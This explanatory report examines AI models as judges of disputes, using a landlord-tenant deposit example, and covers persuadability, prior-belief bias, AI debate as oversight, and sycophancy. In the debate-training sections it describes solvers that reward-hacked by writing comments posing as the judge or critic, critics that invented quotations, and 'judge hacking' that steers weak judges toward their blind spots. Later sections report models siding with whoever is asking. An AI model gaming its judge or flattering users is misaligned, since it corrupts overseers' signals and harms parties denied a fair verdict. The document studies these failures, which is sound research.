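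Two law graduates are too few to establish how human and AI judges differ. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used many more human ratings, though from ordinary people and not lawyers. The study included 631 opening speeches on topics such as banning anonymous posts online. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the others, some by joining together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side, and the researchers had 23 models do the same.

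The larger models mostly ranked the speeches much as people did, but their scores for good and bad speeches were further apart. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, close to the human average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

If models exaggerate differences in the same way when they decide disputes, a stronger advocate would win more often before a model than before a person, even if both agreed about who argued better. Suppose, hypothetically, that a person scores two advocates 0.5 apart and a model scores them 1 apart. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the person would side with the better advocate 62% of the time and the model 73%.

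Whether this happens in real decisions is uncertain, because rating a speech is a different task from deciding who is right. The ratings also combine argument strength and delivery, so the models may have rated either one more harshly.

The five best judges in the study then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them above the expert debaters' speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would agree. The debaters' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, so the judges may partly have preferred text that was written to be read.

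### Judges that already have a view

The one-sided trials suggest that the most capable models form their own opinions of a case. This protects the party with the weaker advocate only if those opinions are sound.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that models confuse how persuasive an argument is with whether they already accept its conclusion. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive a text was from 1 to 7. In one example, the bare statement "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and the same statement with "cannot" in place of "can" scored 6. Neither statement offers evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

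This is an extreme example. Under the first of four sets of instructions, adding "not" to harmful claims raised their average score by 0.8 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Telling models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with the claim did not solve the problem. In most of the inflated ratings the researchers examined, the model noted that the statement lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

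A model might reasonably rate true statements as more convincing than false ones, so the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false. After they trained a small open model on about 1,000 documents praising the doctor, the score it gave the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score it gave a strong argument against the doctor fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average change was much smaller, between one and two points, but it can only have come from what the model had learned about the doctor.

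Seven models that scored debates also gave higher scores to the side they believed, even though both sides' speeches had an identical structure. For harmful stereotypes, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

A judge is supposed to use what it knows, but it may decide badly if it relies on a belief that is wrong, or one that is true in general but doesn't fit the case. For example, a model that assumes landlords usually overcharge for stains might accept a tenant's one-line denial and dismiss a careful reply from the landlord's agent. The less articulate party would gain, but the result would depend no more on the merits than if the judge had rewarded good prose.

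Such a judge would do very well in the trials by Suttle and Lillis, because it would give advocates little influence, decide each case consistently and hold its position against a one-sided argument. The trials can show whether a judge has a firm view or is guessing, but not whether a firm view comes from knowledge or prejudice.

### What would human judges score?

Nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models. Suttle notes that testing this would mean experimenting on judges. Comparisons of people with and without lawyers can't isolate the effect of a lawyer's persuasive skill. *Words Matter*, a study of lawyers' language, notes that there has been little research even on the narrower question of how a lawyer's choice of words affects jurors.

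How worrying these results are depends on how often experienced human judges would side with the stronger advocate. In its most lopsided pair, GPT-5.1 gave the stronger advocate 72% of the wins. If experienced judges would give that advocate 55%, replacing them with GPT-5.1 would cut the other side's chance of winning from 45% to 28%. If they would also give the advocate 72%, the AI judge would only preserve an unfairness that already exists in courts.

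An experiment would need many judges. With 31 judges deciding one case each, the margin of error on a win rate would be about 18 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 65% could be mistaken for an even contest. About 100 verdicts would reduce the margin to ten points. Each judge could decide several cases, but recruiting enough judges would still be hard.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes, and the file included briefs from both sides. In some versions the commander regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the court. These differences had no bearing on the legal question. The researchers also varied whether a precedent supported the conviction or counted against it.

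The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant commander than that of the repentant one, though with so few judges the true difference could be from 8 to 61 points. The commander's repentance had no significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions. When the commander was repentant and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the human judges did.

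Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout was swayed by sympathy and Gemini 3 Pro was not. Posner and Saran doubt that ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o the better judge, since law students who decided the same appeal behaved much as it did.

The result is mildly encouraging for parties who present badly, because a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced people's decisions more than GPT-4o's. But the experiment did not vary the advocates' skill. An AI judge could be unaffected by a defendant's remorse and still favor the better-written brief.

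*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases that lawyers, judges and lay people had assessed in an earlier experiment, and varied whether the evidence of guilt or the evidence of innocence came first. The order affected the ratings of guilt by people and by both models, though GPT-5.2 was less affected than GPT-4o. Most of the earlier research on people reviewed in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* found that they give more weight to what comes last. Sensitivity to order is therefore no reason in itself to prefer a human judge. It is also easier to correct in a model, which can decide the same case in both orders without remembering the first attempt.

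An AI model's persuadability may affect legal decisions even when a human judge is in charge. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle argues that a model used only for research and case analysis still shapes the decisions of the judge it assists, especially if the judge is short of time. He and Lillis want any evaluation of an AI tool for legal decisions to measure and disclose how persuadable the tool is.

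Even if people and models turned out to have the same score, a well-resourced party could have a greater advantage before a model. Human judges differ in their philosophies, and a party often can't know in advance what will persuade the one it gets. If a court used a publicly available model, a party with enough money could test hundreds of drafts on it before the hearing and submit the one that won most often.

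## Debates in which the right answer is known

The appeals in Suttle and Lillis's trials had no agreed right answer, so nobody could tell whether the stronger advocate had led the judge to a better or worse verdict. Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI avoid this problem by having models argue about questions with known answers. They can then see how often the judge is right, and whether more persuasive arguments make the judge more or less accurate.

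In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, which can be a person or a weaker model. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the deposit dispute, debate would be like hearing from both the landlord and the tenant, and consultancy like hearing from only one of them.

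### Stories that the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied debates over questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds of up to 150 words each. Both could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text.

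| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without telling them which answer was right. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The more persuasive the debaters became, the more often the judge was right. Debaters argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage grew with their overall skill.

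More persuasive consultants, unlike more persuasive debaters, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improved their case for wrong ones. The consultant had no opponent to tell the judge what it had left out.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of questions but trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant also made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

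Training changed the debaters and consultants in different ways. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, with 98% of the quoted material in their second speech coming from their first. A different model's ratings of how persuasive the debaters were closely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the match was much weaker for the consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

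Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much the debaters' replies to each other mattered. They gave the judge two speeches together, one for each answer, each written by a consultant who had not seen the other speech. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from reading a case for each answer. These small models may have been poor at refuting each other, so better debaters might gain more from replying. But for a tenant who writes haltingly, the result suggests that getting the main evidence to the judge matters more than a clever reply to the landlord.

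### When one debater is better than the other

Both studies measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. Neither side had a better advocate, so the side with the right answer could benefit from being right. Two parties with different resources would not be evenly matched this way.

Researchers have run many unequal debates, but mainly to rank the debaters. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, in which each debater in a pair argued both answers to a question, and averaged the results. Arnesen and colleagues did much the same, and their fully trained debater beat the version from before the final stage of training 82.5% of the time. These averages show which debater is more persuasive, but not how often the right answer wins when the weaker debater defends it.

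The ratings that Khan and colleagues calculated allow a rough estimate. They used the Elo system, which comes from chess and turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. Let S be the gap in skill between the debaters, and T the number of rating points that a debater gains by arguing for the right answer. When the weaker debater has the right answer:

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − T)/400))

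When the stronger debater has it, S − T becomes −S − T. For two copies of the same model, S is 0.

Their strongest version of GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141, and a version of GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, so S is 201. The model judge's 76% accuracy with two copies of GPT-4 Turbo implies that T is about 196. If being right helps GPT-3.5 just as much, the formula gives these results:

| Debater with the right answer | Debater with the wrong answer | Chance that the judge is right |
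|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 49% |

In this estimate, the gap in skill cancels out the advantage of being right. The real figure in the last row is probably lower, because being right helped weaker debaters less. The estimate combines ratings from several model judges with the accuracy of one, and it may not apply to people. Human judges were about as accurate when copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other as when copies of a Claude model did, although the model judges had rated the Claude model 139 points higher.

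A weak defense of the right answer was also the main cause of human mistakes. People chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and the researchers read every one of these cases. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations poorly, and in 26% it did not respond adequately to its opponent. This happened even though both debaters were the same model.

A debater's skill matters less when the judge can verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

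GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, also tended to favor debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words per argument over those who wrote 100, so the researchers limited the length of arguments.

### The advantage of speaking second

The order of speeches can also make a debate unequal. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying, and has the last word. In a *simultaneous* debate, each side writes its argument for the round without seeing the other's.

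*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 questions of morality and opinion. Four models debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates and the gap in skill may have left little room for speaking order to affect the verdict.

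Swapping the order in which the judge reads the speeches removes position bias in a simultaneous debate, but not in a sequential one, because the second speech answers the first and would make no sense before it. An adjudicator should therefore either let the tenant respond to the landlord's reply to the tenant's statement, or ask both for their statements at the same time.

The experiment also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for a position they already held. Its questions had no right answer, but in debates that have one, a debater may argue better for the right answer because it believes that answer, not because the answer is true. If so, a debater that believes something false could argue for it just as well.

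### People and newer models as judges

Hiding a story from the judge makes debate look more useful, because the debaters supply facts the judge can't get any other way. The benefit is much less certain when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, cites earlier work in which debate without hidden information did not significantly outperform asking the weaker model the question directly.

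In October 2026, the group behind the experiment on speaking order published a study with no hidden text, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Human judges without expertise in these subjects chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of them began with a false general belief about the topic.

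Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, so chance alone would produce a change this large about 3% of the time). Accuracy with a consultant barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main result for debate comes from only about 90 people. The margin of error on their final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore about ten points either way, so they may have done little better than guessing. They also started about ten points lower than the people who heard a consultant, which gave them more room to improve. The result is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people judge more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy.

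In another of the five experiments, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results for language models were mixed:

| Judge model | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
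| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, were significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after hearing a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and might lead them to abandon a correct answer.

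The researchers also gave some models a false general belief in their instructions. The debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy further, from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to argue from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

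### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed. The critic was not assigned a side, so it was closer to an independent expert than to a party's advocate.

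The critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models tested. In those three, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mainly because the judge became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic told it. In one failed pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. Because they studied only five pairs, the researchers treat this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

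A single opening statement from the critic produced nearly all the gain, and adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Adding a second consultant in the programming tests did not help either. An adjudicator might therefore learn more from one competent check of each party's claims than from another exchange of letters, which would also favor the party who writes better.

### Panels of judges

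If judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge who is right more than half the time. When each of three judges is right with probability p:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a three-judge panel is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of a seven-judge panel about 71%. But if a skilled advocate for the wrong answer lowers each judge's chance to 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 29%, so adding judges makes the advocate more likely to win.

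Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of human judges, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The judges were already right most of the time, and the debaters were matched.

Carro and colleagues found in their 2026 study that voting also helped people. When they grouped participants and weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With an ordinary majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers calculated both results from judgments they had already collected, so neither result independently confirms the main finding.

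Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In groups that talked after the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. People who discussed the question with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion could make language models' decisions less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the share of correct group decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, whether or not they were right. Voting without discussion avoided this problem but did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither did increasing the panel from three judges to seven.

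In panels of seven judges that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models showed no gain. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the models or the personalities.

These findings fit a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarize. *Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones.

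The danger is greater in *recursive* debates, in which the debaters break a complicated question into simpler ones until they reach a claim that the judge can assess. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right about 95 out of 100 such claims. If the claims came up at random, the judge would be wrong 5% of the time. But a skilled and dishonest debater could steer the debate towards one of the five claims the judge gets wrong, and so win far more than 5% of the time. The judge's average accuracy would be a poor guide to its accuracy against such a debater.

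Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse panel could reduce this risk, because its members are less likely to share a blind spot. Copies of one model would all make the same mistake, and the majority would repeat it. Carro and colleagues point out that their experiment tests this only in part, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that the judges got wrong.

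### Training models to debate

A judge's weaknesses matter more when its verdicts are used to train the debaters, because training reinforces whatever wins. The debaters may learn to exploit those weaknesses instead of getting better at the task, which is known as *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique in which a second copy of the stronger model argued that the solution was wrong.

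The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution in six of them, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one could gain only if the other lost. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training, so they could see when the rewards stopped reflecting correct mathematics.

In the baseline, the rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to write comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its solutions also used authoritative language and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

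With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the right answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak as training continued. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy does not collapse is safer.

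### Word limits and their cost

This success depended on restraining the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic soon won almost every time. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been correct, but the length of the critiques swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

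To fix this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for exceeding the limit. This kept the contest balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in so few words. In a human dispute, a strict word limit would stop a wealthy landlord from overwhelming the tenant with documents. It could also hurt a tenant who needs more words to explain the same facts, or whose case is more complicated.

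Some critics were told to be fair by confirming correct solutions and raising only serious flaws. By the end of training, they nitpicked as much as critics told to attack, because nitpicking earned higher rewards.

Weaker judges were easier to mislead. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made it nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. A right of reply may matter most when the judge can't check the claims itself. This could explain why rebuttals added so little in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

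The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, without a critic. This led to faster reward hacking than showing one solution, because the judge chose between the two partly on grounds other than correctness. Placing two parties' submissions side by side is no protection if nobody tests what they contain.

Another experiment suggests that being right is not enough to persuade a judge. The researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it directly on that task. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

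Mathematics also suits this method because a judge can check a calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect where there is no objective answer. Even in mathematics, the results vary. In a study that Kenton and colleagues cite, also from 2026, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

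### What an overseer can do about unequal skill

An overseer who controls both debaters can make them equal by using two copies of the same model, with the same word limit and simultaneous speeches. One debater can still have a harder task than the other. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

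When the debaters are different models, the overseer can run the debate twice and have them switch sides. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the verdict did not depend on which model argued for it. Based on the earlier estimate for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, if the two verdicts were independent, the judge would pick the right answer both times in about 45% of cases and the wrong answer both times in about 5%. In the remaining 50%, it would side with the same debater twice and so pick a different answer each time.

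The verdicts that stayed the same after the switch would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single debate with the sides assigned at random. The overseer could send the rest to a better judge or ask for more evidence. In practice, the two verdicts would not be fully independent. A judge with a firm but mistaken view would give the same wrong answer twice, so the switch would not reveal the error.

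In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, an adjudicator could give both parties' evidence to the same two AI models and have each model argue once for each side. This would reduce the advantage of paying for a better chatbot, but a party with better evidence would still have an advantage.

Discarding verdicts the judge is unsure of is simpler, but it works better with human judges than with models. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was less reliable. When only the order of the answers changed, it sometimes reversed its verdict on the same debate and was more than 98% confident both times.

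An overseer can also test a judge before relying on it. For deposit disputes, the overseer could collect cases on which experienced adjudicators agree, assign the better advocate to the losing side, and count how often the judge still reaches the agreed result. A judge that does well when the advocates are equally skilled could do much worse on this test.

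## Disputes in which one party is the model's user

In the trials and debates described so far, both parties usually wrote to a judge that worked for neither of them. Many people instead take a dispute to a chatbot. One party is then the model's *user*, who types the question, decides what to include and reads the answer.

Being the model's user is a different advantage from eloquence. A tenant who writes haltingly has it over a landlord who writes well but isn't in the conversation. Part of the advantage comes from being the one who describes the dispute. The rest comes from training, because developers reward models for answers that please the person asking. The result is *sycophancy*, or siding with the user more than the merits support.

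Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for signs of this in the comparisons between answers that developers use to train models. When users asked for advice, 38% of the answers that people preferred validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of those they rejected. The gap is small, but a model trained on many such comparisons can learn the preference.

Models seem to learn to please anyone they are answering. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conversations in which the other speaker was labeled "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic towards people whose names did not appear in those conversations as towards "John". The researchers also found directions in the internal activity of small models that help the models identify whom they are addressing. Strengthening these directions made models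 trained as assistants more sycophantic, but did not have this effect on the same models before that training.

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the £400, and the answer favors the tenant. This could happen for three reasons other than the tenant being right.

The chatbot may have *only one party's account*. If the tenant doesn't mention that one of the stains is paint, the chatbot can't consider that. A careful human adviser would make the same mistake, so it can happen without bias.

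The model may have *adopted the user's framing*. A tenant who asks "How do I get back the money my landlord is stealing?" may go on to give every relevant fact, but the question assumes that the landlord is stealing. A chatbot that starts drafting a demand letter has accepted that assumption without checking it.

Or the model may *favor the user* even when it has both accounts and a neutral question. This is the clearest case of bias, because the model's only reason to favor the tenant is that the tenant asked.

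Each problem has its own remedy. A chatbot can ask what the landlord would say, restate the question neutrally, or decide the case without knowing which party is asking. Making the chatbot less friendly would not necessarily help. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can be warm and validating without changing its judgment. A chatbot could sympathize with the tenant at length and still say that the landlord is right, so verdicts are better evidence of side-taking than tone.

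### The same dispute with the sides swapped

Christian and Mazor (2026) isolated the third effect in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They prepared 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance or a roommate's dirty dishes. Each dispute had two first-person accounts of the same facts, one from each party.

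Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one labeled "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story", and the model had to say whether it sided with "You" or "Them". The researchers then swapped the labels but kept both accounts the same word for word, so eloquence or a missing fact can't explain the difference. They also ran each version with the accounts in the opposite order and averaged the results, so position bias can't explain it either.

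They measured how far the labels moved the model's verdict:

shift = log-odds of siding with party A when A is the user − log-odds of siding with A when B is the user

A judge unaffected by the labels would have a log-odds shift of 0. The average shift was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1.

These shifts are very large. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise consider even, its average shift would lead it to side with party A about 99% of the time if A were the user and about 1% of the time if B were, assuming each labeling accounts for half of the shift.

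Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Christian and Mazor warn that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, since they harm different people. A model with an average shift of 0 could still treat many of its users, or their opponents, unfairly.

The experiment probably overstates how one-sided the models would be in a normal conversation. They had to answer in one word, so they could not reason first or divide the blame. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight leaning, as in the tests with German dialects. The researchers also did not decide who was right in each dispute, so the experiment shows that the verdicts depended on who was asking, but not how many verdicts were wrong.

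### Why instructions failed and a second copy helped

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to favor the user. Christian and Mazor tried three instructions:

| Instruction | Effect on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Do not be sycophantic or biased towards the person asking | Shift of −5.94, against the user |
| Ignore the fact that one party is the user | Still favored the user |
| Answer as if you didn't know which party was the user | Still favored the user |

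The first instruction overcorrected, producing a shift of −5.94, which would leave the user with about a 5% chance of winning the same even dispute. With the other two instructions, the shift was between 2.5 and 6.6, which would give the user a 78% to 96% chance. None of the three instructions had much effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose shift stayed above 11.

The instructions may fail because a model can't work out how it would have answered with less information. Christian and Mazor found the same problem with race and gender. They asked models for decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared the answers with those the models gave when the file left out race and gender. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without those details moved its answers further from the ones it gave when the details were actually missing, raising the average distance from 3.85 to 9.24 on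 the log-odds scale.

People have similar trouble ignoring what they know. Unlike a person, though, a model can be copied, so a program can give the dispute to a fresh copy without saying who is asking. In this experiment, the fresh copy read the accounts of "Person D" and "Person Q" (the letters varied), so it had no user to favor. The original model then received the copy's verdict and gave the final answer.

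This reduced the bias more than any of the instructions did, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-7B also adopted verdicts more often when they favored the user.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer and overrode it. A simpler possible explanation is that the original model combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning towards the user. It would then override verdicts against the user more often, without anything like a decision to be unfair.

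Either way, the remaining bias comes from letting the original model make the final decision. A deposit scheme could avoid this by using the copy's verdict directly, or by never telling the model which party is asking. It should not rely on the model to hide this information itself. When Christian and Mazor let models decide whether to consult a copy about a dispute, the models rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

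Blinding also has limits outside the laboratory. Both accounts in this experiment were in the first person, so neither revealed which party was the user. In practice, a tenant using the model might write "I" throughout and describe the landlord in the third person, which would identify the tenant as the user. Hiding the tenant's identity also can't make up for a landlord's account that the tenant never supplied.

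### Telling both sides that they are right

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel give only their own side. Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when each party to the same conflict does this separately.

The researchers started with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these writers not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then gave each version to a model in a separate conversation, asked for a verdict of at fault or not at fault, and measured the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

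On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%, followed by GPT-5 with 22% and GPT-4o with 40%. Several open models had rates of about two-thirds.

Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy* and argue that a person would endorse only one side, whatever their values. That is true of a person who has heard both sides, but someone who hears one account at a time, with the worst parts left out, could reasonably find each narrator not at fault. Their test therefore combines all three effects, while Christian and Mazor's test measures only the last.

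Leniency could produce the same result. A model that ignored the stories and randomly answered "not at fault" 69% of the time would clear both narrators in 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%, of pairs. Counting how often a model blames both narrators would help detect such leniency.

The retold stories are another weakness. Wang (2026) checked them in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week research project, and found that 52% had lost important details. If a retelling omits what put the narrator in the wrong, "not at fault" is the correct answer. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it was still substantial.

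Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user seemed to be asking about other people. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and a large Llama model's rose from 67% to 68%. The slant of the story therefore seems to matter much more here than whether the user is in it. If so, when a user describes only one side, hiding their identity would help little, and asking for the other side would help more.

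A chatbot that tells each party they are right can make a dispute harder to settle. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. If a landlord and a tenant each consult a chatbot before mediation, both may arrive more certain that they are right.

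### Chat apps, developer access and memory

Researchers usually test models through an *API*, a connection that lets software send requests directly to the model. The public mostly uses chat apps, where companies add their own instructions and features. Klem and Peters (November 2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave 1,000 of the paired stories to four models through both the API and the apps, and collected the apps' answers in May 2026.

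| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, chat app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the rate was much higher in the app. The differences remained when the researchers repeated the app test three times. Since both routes received the same stories, flaws in the retellings are unlikely to explain the differences.

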